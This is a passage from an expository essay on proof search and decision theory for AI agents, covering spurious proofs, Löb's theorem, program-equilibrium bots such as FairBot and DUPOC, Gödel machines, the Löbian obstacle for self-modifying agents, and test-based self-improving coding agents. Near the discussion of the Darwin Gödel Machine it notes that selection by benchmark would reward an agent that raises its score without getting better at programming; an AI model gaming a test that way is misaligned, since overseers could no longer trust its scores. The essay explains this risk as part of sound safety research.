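But there may be other proofs. In logic, a sentence of the form "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if A in fact takes both boxes, it is true that if A() = 1, then U() = 0. It is also true that if A() = 1, then U() = 42, or any other conclusion. If U is an ordinary program that halts, S can prove that A() = 2 by tracing the run, so it can prove these sentences too.

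Suppose A finds a proof of "if A() = 1, then U() = 0" before it finds the useful one. It compares 0 with 1,000 and takes both boxes. That decision makes "A() = 1" false, which makes the conditional true. The proof is valid, but the agent has lost $999,000. People call such a proof spurious.

Nobody had a satisfactory definition of spurious proofs, so the agent could not simply be told to ignore them. One suggestion in the comments under Slepnev's post was to discard "if P, then Q" when the shortest way to prove it is to disprove P or to prove Q. The objection in reply was that someone could tweak the formal system to make certain proofs longer than others and so trap the agent. Correct behaviour would then depend on the exact order in which the agent goes through proofs.

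### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov's solution was to add a step before the search for payoffs:

```
for a in (1, 2):
    if S proves "A() ≠ a":
        return a
```

If there is a proof in the formal system S that the agent A will not take some action, A immediately takes it. This rule is called "playing chicken with the universe". If S proved that A() ≠ 1, for example, A would return 1 and S would have proved a falsehood. So if S is sound, there is no action that S can prove A will not take, and A never has to act on the rule.

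This also removes the spurious proofs. Suppose S proves that if A() = 1, then U() = 42. S also proves that if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000. Since U() cannot have both values, S would then also prove that A() ≠ 1. But a sound S never proves that, so it does not prove the sentence about 42. The only payoffs A can find are the two genuine ones, so A takes the closed box. S cannot carry out this argument itself, because the argument relies on S being sound.

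A halts and returns 1, but S must not be able to prove that A() = 1. If it could, it could also prove that A() ≠ 2, and A would then return 2. Yet S can always prove what an ordinary halting program returns by tracing its run. Slepnev and Nesov avoid this contradiction by giving A a halting oracle.

A needs the oracle anyway. In the new step, A checks whether a proof exists. When S is sound, no such proof exists, so a search without a limit would never end. The oracle instead tells A whether a program that searches for such a proof ever halts. A's run now includes oracle answers that S cannot check, so S cannot turn a record of the run into a proof.

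### A limit instead of an oracle

Nobody can build a halting oracle, so the agent can instead be given a maximum proof length. Nesov had worked out the chicken rule for agents of this kind some months earlier. Such an agent always halts, because there are only finitely many texts to check. Suppose it considers payoff proofs of up to N symbols. If it found both a spurious and a genuine proof about the payoff of some action, combining them would prove, in slightly more than 2N symbols, that it does not take that action. The chicken rule therefore has to search somewhat beyond 2N symbols. S can still prove what the agent does by tracing its run, but that proof has to record the whole search, so it is far too long for the agent to find.

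On Newcomb's problem, this agent also gets the million if N is large enough to allow the two genuine proofs. Slepnev objects that N is "a magic constant in the code" that one cannot derive from the universe program. In a more complicated universe, the useful proofs may be longer than N symbols, and the designer has no way to know how much longer. The oracle version doesn't need such a constant. If S can prove what each action leads to, the agent takes the best action, and in that sense it is optimal relative to S.

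This kind of optimality means little if some action has no provable payoff. The original agent gives up in that case. One commenter proposed treating such an action as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work but did not want to call the result optimal. Such cases often arise in games where the players have different payoffs, and he had no good solution for those.

### A predictor that cannot keep up

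Proof search can also go wrong when the predictor has less computing power than the agent. Suppose the predictor cannot run the agent, and instead searches all proofs of up to n symbols and puts the million in the closed box only if one shows that A() = 1. Suppose also that the agent can search far enough to find a proof containing a full record of the predictor's search.

The agent can then prove what is in the closed box. Whatever the amount, taking both boxes provably yields $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. The predictor therefore cannot have found a proof that A() = 1, so the closed box is empty and the agent gets $1,000. A program that takes only the closed box without deliberating would get the million, because the predictor can find a very short proof of what it does.

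So the extra computing power has made the agent worse off. Commenters on Slepnev's post call this problem ASP, for "agent simulates predictor", and count it among the "unfair" problems for which the theory had no good answer. No agent can do well against every predictor, since a predictor could simply punish agents for the way they are written. But this predictor rewards any agent whose decision to take one box is easy enough to prove, regardless of how the agent is written.

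### Löb's theorem

Two agents that try to prove things about each other can avoid the regress that two agents face when they simulate each other. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that one agent doesn't have to prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on.

Let S be a formal system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, and let φ be any sentence in its language. Löb's theorem is that if S proves "if φ has a proof in S, then φ", then S proves φ.

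The condition is much harder to meet than it looks. Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic will agree that if it proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture holds. But Peano arithmetic can prove that sentence only if it can also prove the conjecture itself. The same is true of any other statement, which makes it hard for an AI system to trust a successor that reasons in the same formal system. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If φ is a contradiction, meeting the condition means that S proves its own consistency, and S then proves the contradiction too.

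The proof uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself:

```
Ψ:  if Ψ has a proof in S, then φ
```

Such a sentence exists for the same reason that a program can contain its own text. The argument then goes as follows.

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. S can check that proof, so S also proves that Ψ has one. By Ψ, φ follows, so φ has a proof too. S can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if Ψ has a proof, then φ has a proof".
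2. By assumption, S proves "if φ has a proof, then φ". Together with step 1, this gives "if Ψ has a proof, then φ".
3. That is exactly what Ψ states, so S has now proved Ψ.
4. S can check this proof of Ψ as well. It therefore proves that Ψ has a proof, and by step 2 it proves φ.

There is no infinite chain, because the self-reference is in the sentence Ψ and the proof only has to use it twice.

### Cooperation by proof

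*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) used the theorem to analyse an agent called FairBot. FairBot cooperates with an opponent if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise it defects. If Peano arithmetic is sound, nobody can exploit FairBot, since it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

Let φ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself". If φ has a proof, then FairBot cooperates by definition, so φ is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication from FairBot's definition. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves φ, and both copies cooperate. Slepnev first found this result, in an unpublished draft.

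FairBot defects only when no proof exists, and the theorem shows that one does. This rules out mutual defection, even though it might seem just as consistent for neither copy to find a proof.

The two agents don't have to be identical. Let A be "the first agent cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". By definition, a proof of B makes A true and a proof of A makes B true. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each, so it makes both true, and Löb's theorem applies to "A and B". The agents can be written in different programming languages and can search different formal systems, as long as the systems have enough in common for the argument to work. This is much better than an older solution, a program that cooperates only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own. Two such programs defect against each other if one contains an extra comment.

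FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get 3 points instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent defects against a program that always defects before it will cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against programs that always cooperate.

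PrudentBot has to look for its second proof in a system stronger than Peano arithmetic. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because it finds no proof that this program cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects requires showing that Peano arithmetic does not prove the false statement that the program cooperates, and Peano arithmetic cannot show this about itself. PrudentBot therefore uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

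Nobody could run either agent as a program. When FairBot's opponent defects, no proof of cooperation exists, and without a limit the search would go on forever. Barasz and colleagues instead define their agents as formulas of arithmetic, which amounts to giving them an oracle. One can still calculate what these agents do, because their behaviour depends only on which sentences about the players' actions are provable. This lets us describe it in provability logic, a simple formal language with a symbol □ for "has a proof". FairBot's game against itself becomes the condition "p if and only if □p", and the only solution in this logic is that p is true. There is a method that solves any system of such conditions in finite time, and two of the authors wrote a program that uses it to check the paper's results. *From halting oracles to modal logic* describes how to translate Slepnev and Nesov's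 agent into provability logic too.

### Agents that always halt

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) removed the oracle. Its FairBot_k searches only proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that the opponent cooperates. This limit guarantees that FairBot_k halts on every input, even an opponent that runs forever, whereas simulating such an opponent would never finish. To cooperate, FairBot_k must still prove that the opponent halts on FairBot_k's code, since the opponent can't return "cooperate" without halting.

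Most people expect two copies of FairBot_k to defect, because each seems to be waiting for the other until the limit runs out. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one.

Löb's original theorem does not settle the matter, since the proof might be longer than k characters. In Critch's version, p(k) is a statement about a number k, such as "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k", and f is a computable function. The theorem is:

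```
If S proves:      for all k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k)
                  characters, then p(k)
then, for some threshold K,
S proves:         for all k > K, p(k)
```

For this to hold, f(k) has to grow fast enough, and how fast depends on the proof system. Critch assumes that the system can write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does, and that it allows abbreviations, so a long expression needs to be written out only once. He also needs S to be able to prove, in at most E(n) characters, that φ has a proof of n characters whenever it has one. Critch thinks it reasonable to expect E(n) to be proportional to n in practical theorem provers, though he doesn't prove it. In that case, f(k) only has to grow faster than log k.

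For FairBot_k, f(k) is k, which grows much faster than log k. The proof each copy needs is short because S has a single proof, of some fixed length, that covers every k above the threshold. Applying it to a particular k adds only a few symbols and the number itself. If k is 10^100, the number takes 333 binary digits to write, while the agent searches proofs of up to 10^100 characters. So for all sufficiently large k, the proof fits within the limit and both copies cooperate.

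Critch extends the result to pairs of different agents. Any two agents cooperate if each cooperates whenever there is a sufficiently short proof that the other will, and if the limits on proof length are large enough. These limits allow for the length of the opponent's source code.

Critch also considers an objection from causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes. If the two programs run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, neither answer affects the other, so it seems that either program could do better by printing "defect". Critch replies that no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. A program that would print "defect" is a different program, and FairBot would have found no proof that it cooperates.

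### The cost of looking

None of these results gives a value for the threshold K, and in practice blind search can find only the shortest proofs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call their search method "terribly inefficient" but point out that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both agents start with the known proof of mutual cooperation, they finish in a fraction of a second. But agents with different code would need different proofs, and finding those takes a search guided by heuristics. One of the paper's ten open problems is to build such agents so that they cooperate on an ordinary computer.

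Simulation can also be made to halt. Critch and colleagues mention a version that Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019. His agent cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent, so a chain of simulations almost certainly ends. Oesterheld argued that this is more efficient than proving things about the opponent.

### Surprises with limited proofs

Critch and colleagues call FairBot_k DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They compare it with CUPOD(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will defect. CUPOD seems kinder because it defects only against opponents that also defect, so it never exploits anyone.

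With a proof limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because ten characters are not enough to prove anything about it. With a limit of a billion, it finds the proof and defects. For large k, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with the actions exchanged. If there is a short enough proof that CUPOD defects against CUPOD, then it does defect, so by Critch's theorem such a proof exists. DUPOC, which defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, cooperates with itself, although about 95% of the around 100 computer science students and faculty members at talks on this work guessed, after five minutes of discussion, that it would defect.

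Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen between human institutions. Two organisations that cooperate only because they do not understand each other well might start to defect once they become more transparent to each other. Critch and colleagues advise such organisations to adopt DUPOC-like policies before that happens.

Another of their agents, DIMCID, acts on a spurious proof. It defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. The 2022 paper gives its game against an unconditional cooperator as an easy exercise, with mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, report that Löb's theorem refutes this answer. The reason is that if DIMCID finds a proof of this conditional, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and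 the conditional true. So a short enough proof of the conditional would make it true, and by Critch's theorem, such a proof exists for large k. DIMCID finds it and defects, even though its opponent would have cooperated either way.

### When a search fails

Löb's theorem helps when a proof would make its own conclusion true. It does not directly apply when an agent acts because its search failed, as in several of the open problems from 2022, including the game between DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k). Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions, and DUPOC cannot be the one that is exploited. But they saw a gap in this argument, because the proof checker inside the programs does not swap the two actions.

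Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by choosing a proof system that adds to Peano arithmetic two symbols for the actions and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols turns any proof into another proof of the same length. DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC defects. The exchange turns each of these sentences into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect although DUPOC had proved that it cooperates, which is impossible in a sound system. So for every k, both searches fail, DUPOC defects, and CUPOD cooperates. This confirms the conjecture for one proof system. In a system that distinguishes between the two actions, exchanging them in a proof need not produce another proof.

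Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, using about 159,000 lines of code, most of which AI agents wrote. They proved what DUPOC and CUPOD would do instead of running them, because the searches are finite but far too long.

In other games the outcome depends on whether one agent can prove, within its own limit, that another agent's search failed. Such a proof may have to be long. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that looks for a proof of up to k symbols that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, much like an agent that plays chicken with the universe. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proved statement would be false. So the program defects against itself, but no proof of up to k symbols shows this. A proof that the search fails would need only a few more lines to show that the program defects, so it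 must itself be about k symbols long or longer.

PrudentBot avoids the corresponding difficulty by using a stronger formal system, but Duclaux and colleagues write that for agents with a length limit, the only option is a larger limit. Their example is CupodTrollBot, an agent that cooperates with every program except CUPOD. When it meets DUPOC, it searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, fails to find one and cooperates. DUPOC would cooperate too if it could prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates, but it would have to prove that a search of k symbols fails. If DUPOC can do this for large k, then the formal system can prove, in about n symbols, that no proof of up to n symbols derives a contradiction in it. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, nobody has determined whether that is possible, so it is not known whether DUPOC cooperates with CupodTrollBot.

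## What must a self-rewriting AI prove about its new code?

A Gödel machine is a program that may replace any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, once it proves that switching to the new code now will earn more reward than keeping the old code. It does not have to prove that the new code halts. Schmidhuber set out the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003) at IDSIA, where Hutter had designed M and AIXItl, and revised it until 2006.

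### Acting and searching side by side

The machine's initial software, p, has two parts that share the processor. One is a policy that reads inputs and chooses actions, and any existing learning algorithm will do. The other is a proof searcher:

```
policy:           read inputs, act, collect reward
proof searcher:   write a program, switchprog, and a proof about it
                  if the proof ends in the target theorem:
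                      run switchprog
                  otherwise try again
```

The target theorem states that running switchprog now yields higher utility than leaving p as it is. Utility normally means the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime, but a designer may choose any other goal that can be written as a formula, such as maximizing the worst-case reward. Switchprog can overwrite all of p or change a single line.

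Until the machine finds a proof, it acts as its initial policy would, only more slowly, because the search takes some of its time. The initial policy could even be AIXItl, with its enormously long set-up. Schmidhuber imagines a world in which the best action is to press a lever repeatedly. Given simple axioms about that world, a short proof shows that the machine would do better to abandon the set-up and start pressing. AIXItl could never abandon its own set-up, because its proof search is a fixed part of the program.

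### What the axioms have to describe

To prove something about its own future, the machine needs premises about everything that affects it. Schmidhuber's axioms describe:

- the hardware, meaning how the memory changes from one cycle to the next (for example, that the instruction pointer goes up by one unless the program jumps);
- the rewards and costs, including the cost of every instruction the machine executes;
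- the environment, about which the axioms may say very little (that some computable probability distribution governs it) or enough to predict it completely;
- the initial contents of the memory, including p;
- the utility function;
- ordinary mathematics, including probability theory.

So p has to contain a description of p. This is possible for the same reason that a program can print its own text.

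The machine also has an instruction that reads part of its memory and adds the contents to the current proof, along with the time of reading. The machine then doesn't have to derive those contents from its initial state, since the computation has already happened. Schmidhuber remarks that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it outputs. The instruction must do nothing if reading a value might change it.

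If the system's axioms describe the world wrongly, a valid proof can lead to a harmful rewrite. Schmidhuber accepts that real hardware makes errors, and suggests that a realistic machine would prove only that statements hold with a certain probability.

### Why the target theorem includes the value of waiting

One bit of the memory, called switchbit, determines whether the machine hands control to switchprog. The target theorem compares two versions of the machine's state at some time t₁ that differ only in this bit:

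```
utility(state at t₁ with switchbit = 1)  >  utility(state at t₁ with switchbit = 0)
```

The target theorem is about how much reward follows when one bit of the state is changed. It is not an "if P, then Q" sentence of the kind that exposed Slepnev and Nesov's agent to spurious proofs, so a proof that the bit will in fact be 0 does not allow arbitrary conclusions about what would happen if it were 1.

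With switchbit at 0, the machine keeps running p, which keeps searching. The right-hand side therefore includes the benefit of any rewrite the searcher would find later. Suppose the machine would collect 100 more units of reward if it never changed its code, and the searcher has found a rewrite that raises this to 110. If the searcher continued for another hour, it would find a different rewrite that raises the total to 150, even after the lost hour. Leaving p alone then yields 150, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false, and a sound system cannot prove it.

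Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem is the general form of this argument. Whenever the machine rewrites itself, doing so has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. He assumes only that the formal system is consistent. Consistency is enough if a finite calculation from true axioms could determine both utilities, because the system could then refute a false target theorem and so could not also prove it. Consistency may not be enough for an unlimited future, since a consistent system can prove false statements about what happens eventually.

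"Globally optimal" suggests more than the theorem establishes. The comparison is only with what this particular searcher would find, given its axioms and the time it has. A far better program doesn't affect the comparison if the searcher would need longer than the machine's lifetime to find it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself, and it still holds if the machine searches without success until it is switched off.

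Some target theorems may be easy to prove, even though the machine has to take its own future discoveries into account. Schmidhuber points out that a proof need only show which utility is larger, without calculating either one. For example, the machine might easily prove that a rewrite is worth installing if it doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes almost no time to install. The proof wouldn't require knowing how much reward the machine will eventually collect.

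He also allows a weaker target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, so the machine changes itself as soon as it proves that the change does no harm. In his example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 pm and the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that it should set off now and leave the details for later.

The left-hand side covers everything the new code will do, including any later rewrites. Schmidhuber therefore argues that the machine needs no separate level of reasoning about how to improve its improvements. The same comparison applies to changing its goal, so the machine can adopt a new utility function only if it proves that doing so is better according to the present one.

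### Where halting comes in

Neither the machine as a whole nor its new code has to halt. In the world with the lever, the best rewrite is an endless loop, and the machine may delete its proof searcher to make the loop faster. A loop that achieves nothing will normally fail the test, because the machine can't prove that the loop brings more reward.

Halting matters inside the Gödel machine's proof searcher because it searches through programs that write proofs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. M and AIXItl instead go through all proofs in order of length. A short program can write a very long proof if the proof has a regular pattern, so the Gödel machine can find some proofs that a search by length would never reach in practice. The instructions for extending a proof can add only axioms, observations and valid inferences, so the result needs no further checking.

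A proof technique may run forever, so the searcher limits its running time with a version of Levin search, which proceeds in phases numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase i, a technique l bits long gets 2^(i−l) steps, provided that i is at least l. The searcher runs each technique until it halts, makes an error or uses up its steps, then undoes the technique's changes to the working memory and goes on to the next. A 10-bit technique gets one step in phase 10, 1,024 in phase 20 and about a million in phase 30. If it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, it succeeds in phase 20, by which time the searcher has used at most about two million steps on all the techniques together.

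If a technique takes f(k) steps to find proofs of difficulty k, the searcher needs at most a constant times f(k) steps. For the 10-bit technique the constant is about 2,000, and as in any Levin search it doubles with every extra bit. After a success, the searcher can spend half its time on techniques that build on the one that worked, which may make later proofs much easier to find.

Proofs can also arrive too late. A target theorem refers to a specific time t₁, because the machine's state keeps changing while the searcher works. When the machine finds a proof of the theorem, it checks whether it can still set switchbit before t₁. If it can't, the proof is useless and the search continues. If it can, it sets the bit, waits until t₁ has passed and starts switchprog.

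Time also matters because the utility function counts the reward the machine collects during its life. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that will live for 100 years and has a hard problem to solve. It might prove that it should spend the first ten years building faster hardware. A machine with only five years left could not prove this, since the new hardware would come too late. So the machine may need to prove how long a piece of code takes to run, but only where this affects its reward.

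### What Schmidhuber concedes

Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies to the machine's axioms, so even with unlimited computing power the machine must ignore any change that it cannot prove is an improvement. Schmidhuber concedes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which it never proves any target theorem. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) cites Rice's theorem and Blum's speed-up theorem as sources of such cases. Schmidhuber thinks they matter little in practice, because Rice's theorem concerns behaviour on infinitely many inputs and a real machine meets only a limited number of events.

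A machine with limited resources also misses improvements whose proofs are too long for its memory or take too much time to find. This is probably the more serious limitation. Schmidhuber answers the objection that automated theorem proving is very hard by saying that humans face the same limits, and that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either." But people routinely install new code without such a proof. They try it out and keep the old version in case something breaks. A few tests may give good evidence that an improvement is real, even if nobody could derive it from axioms about the hardware and the world.

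Schmidhuber ends the 2006 version with the open practical question of which useful theorems to add to the initial axioms so that the searcher does not have to prove them from scratch.

### A successor that also relies on proofs

Another difficulty arises when the new code will itself act on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013, after two workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that studied the theory of safe AI. They modelled self-modification with "tiling agents". A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, and these do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced a draft of their paper, explains that the most straightforward way to formalise this leads to a difficulty of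 the kind Gödel discovered, which they named the Löbian obstacle.

For example, suppose an operating system must never overwrite a certain file. Version 1 installs an update only if it comes with a proof, in a formal system S, that the update is safe, meaning that neither the update nor any later version it installs will overwrite the file. Version 2 runs faster but has the same rule for updates. To install it, version 1 needs a proof in S that version 2 is safe.

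It is easy to prove that version 2 does not overwrite the file itself. The difficulty is proving that it never installs a program that does. Let version 3 be a program whose only instruction overwrites the file. S can prove that version 3 is unsafe, and version 2 will install it only if S also proves that it is safe. To prove that version 2 never installs version 3, S would therefore have to prove that it contains no proof of version 3's safety. Since S already proves that version 3 is unsafe, a proof that it is safe would make S inconsistent. To rule out that proof, S would have to prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem, S cannot do so if it is consistent.

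Version 1 therefore rejects version 2, although both follow the same rule and that rule is safe if S is sound. It would even reject an exact copy of itself. The missing premise is that, for any update v, if S proves that v is safe, then v is safe. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this for a particular v only if it can already prove that v is safe. Version 1 would have to examine every future update in advance, which defeats the purpose of leaving that job to a better successor.

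The same difficulty arises when a Gödel machine evaluates a replacement for its proof searcher. If a rewrite speeds up some other subroutine but leaves the searcher unchanged, the machine may be able to compare the futures with and without the rewrite without showing that what the searcher proves is true, since it relies on the same searcher in both. With a new searcher, it has to show that the rewrites that searcher later approves will increase reward. Schmidhuber is right that a proof of the target theorem would cover all those later rewrites, but Löb's theorem limits when the machine can find such a proof.

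### Keeping the update mechanism fixed

The operating system example comes from *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015), which discusses several ways to let the system accept updates. The simplest is to forbid changes to the update mechanism. Version 1 then requires a proof that the new version behaves safely until the next update, and compares texts to check that the new version has either the same proof checker and the same rule or no update mechanism. People have to establish only once that the checker is sound and that its conclusions are true. The drawback is that the system can never improve its update mechanism.

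The theorem prover Milawa has a less rigid rule. It can replace its whole proof checker if given a proof that the new checker accepts only statements the old one could also prove. The new checker may be much faster, and nobody has to prove that either checker is sound, since the new one cannot introduce new errors. But this rule does not let Milawa switch to a stronger set of axioms, even if they are true.

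Whoever submits an update to any of these systems must find a proof and supply it with the update. The system then only has to run a proof checker, which always halts.

### Successors with weaker axioms

Another remedy is to let each version use a stronger formal system than its successor. Suppose S₀ is Peano arithmetic, S₁ is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that whatever S₀ proves is true, and so on. A version that reasons in S₅ can then approve a successor that reasons in S₄, because S₅ includes the axiom that whatever S₄ proves is true. But the next successor must use S₃, and after five updates the system is left with S₀ and can't approve any further version that relies on proofs. The chain can start at any number, but someone has to choose that number beforehand, and each update weakens the system's reasoning.

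Limiting the length of proofs leads to a similar descent. If version 2 accepts only proofs of up to n symbols, there are finitely many such proofs, so S can prove, by checking them all, that version 2 will never install anything unsafe. But that argument takes far more than n symbols, so each version would need a much higher limit than the next.

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented model polymorphism, a way around this descent, in HOL4, software for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). They first needed HOL to be able to reason about itself. Earlier work had described HOL inside HOL and shown that whatever this inner copy proves is true in every model of it, meaning every interpretation that makes its axioms true. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that constructs a model in which the inner statements mean the same as the outer ones. So if the inner copy proves that zero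 is not the successor of any number, the outer system can conclude this too.

By Gödel's second theorem, this conclusion requires an assumption that the inner copy does not have. The assumption here is that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is an infinite size so large that the sets below it satisfy all the axioms of set theory. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that such a cardinal exists. With two such cardinals, one larger than the other, the inner copy can assume one as well, and with n + 1 of them it can assume n, so the assumptions again form a descending chain.

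Model polymorphism keeps the number of cardinals as a variable. Let C(t) be the assumption that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. The system accepts an update v only with a proof of the first of these two statements, and the reflection principle then yields the second:

```
proved about v:     for all t, if C(t),     then v is safe for t updates
what follows:       for all t, if C(t + 1), then v is safe for t updates
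```

The second statement requires one more cardinal than the first. But installing v counts as one update, so if v is safe for t further updates, the old version is safe for t + 1. Hence, for all t, if C(t + 1) holds, the old version is safe for t + 1 updates. This has the same form as the statement the system requires of v, so v and every later version can use the same argument about their own successors.

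The drawback is that someone outside the system has to assume C(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of infinity that set theorists often assume exists. Most mathematicians would not expect such an assumption to lead to a contradiction, but no amount of testing could confirm it, and it is odd for the safety of a file to depend on it.

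The implementation took about 1,800 lines of code and another 1,000 lines of proof. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar undertook it because people had done little practical work on proof systems that model themselves, and theory alone might give a wrong idea of where the difficulties lie. They did run into problems that the theory had not suggested. The most important came from polymorphism in HOL, which lets a single definition apply to many types of object. They had not yet built an agent that reasons in this way, and their next goal was to build toy versions of one.

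### Probabilities instead of certainty

An agent may not need to prove that its successor is right if expecting good results is enough. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, but he did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. The paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility, including agents that use several versions of updateless decision theory. These agents approve a successor because they expect good results, which still allows some chance of disaster. For the operating system, this would mean giving up the guarantee that no version ever overwrites the file.

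### Systems that test their new code

Before he designed the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber worked on programs that modified themselves without proofs. His success-story algorithm, from the 1990s, measures how quickly a learner has collected reward since each change it made to itself, and undoes changes that did not speed this up. The algorithm solved a task that was complex for its time, but Schmidhuber considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because measuring how useful a change has been does not show that it was the best one to make.

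Large language models made it much easier to generate plausible changes to a program, and self-improving systems have since returned to testing. Jenny Zhang and colleagues describe one in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). Despite its name, it does not look for proofs. It starts with a coding agent, which is a language model together with the code that gives it tools and instructions, and it lets the agent edit that code. In each round it does the following:

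1. Choose one or more parents from an archive of agents.
2. Let each parent modify a copy of its own code.
3. Test the resulting children on programming tasks.
4. Add the ones that work to the archive and discard the others.

The archive keeps many agents, not just the best so far, because a mediocre agent may be an ancestor of an excellent one. The language model itself stays the same. The agents' score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages.

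The procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive is fixed, so the Darwin Gödel Machine is less free to change itself than Schmidhuber's machine. Several related systems differ in what they can edit and how they choose. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes three of them:

- Gödel Agent changes its own code while it is running.
- Live-SWE-Agent improves its tools in the course of working on a software problem.
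- The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the whole family of its descendants instead of by its own score alone.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine comes closest to the reasoning behind the target theorem, since both value a change for the later changes it makes possible, but the machine estimates this value from samples. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that another system, Hyperagents, whose procedure for making changes can itself be changed, brought gains in more than one domain. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), the agents improve by sharing their experience.

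Like AIXItl, these systems need a time limit, since a child program could loop forever. Unlike AIXItl, they have no proof that the score they use to compare programs is valid beyond the tasks they tested. Suppose a rewrite introduces an error that affects one task in 10,000. A test of 500 randomly chosen tasks would miss it about 95% of the time. A proof about all inputs would rule out the error, provided that the proven statement covers that kind of error.

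Testing also gives weaker evidence about later generations. A score describes only the agent that took the test, and the next version may have different faults. The proof that Schmidhuber requires would cover the next version too, though the Löbian obstacle shows how demanding that requirement is. Benchmark scores also have no equivalent of his condition on changes of goal. If an agent raises its score without getting better at programming, the selection procedure will treat this as an improvement.

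By contrast, the Darwin Gödel Machine can adopt any improvement that shows up in its tests, even if no one could prove it, and it needs no axioms about the world. It can also tolerate more mistakes. When a Gödel machine overwrites itself, the earlier version may not survive, but a bad child of the Darwin Gödel Machine is only one program among many, and its parent is still in the archive. This protection lasts only while the agents are being tested in isolation, because going back to the parent does not undo what a child has already done outside.

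## What if a program can be neither run to the end nor proved to halt?

In some proposals, a program defines an AI system's goal even though the system will never run it. The designers write down a computation, and the AI tries to act so that the computation's output would be as high as possible. The computation may be far too long for any physical computer to run, and there may be no proof that it halts.

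*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares a goal of this kind to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That number is easy to define, but nobody will ever count it out. Mathematicians still know from the prime number theorem that about one in 9 × 10^29 numbers in that range is prime. The hope is that an AI could have similarly good beliefs about its goal without computing it. But unlike a count of primes, which must eventually finish, a computation that defines a goal might run forever.

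### A person with an unlimited computer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for giving an AI a procedure that works out what is good, instead of a description of what is good. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned this into a mathematical definition, roughly as follows:

1. Scan a person's brain. Define H as the model of that brain that a brute-force search through possible models would find to explain the scans.
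2. Define T, an idealised computer with unlimited power, and give the simulated person H access to it.
3. Let H think for as long as H likes. H can use T to create a pleasant place to work, simulate colleagues or simulate whole worlds.
4. At the end, H outputs a number U, which is the utility that the AI tries to maximize.

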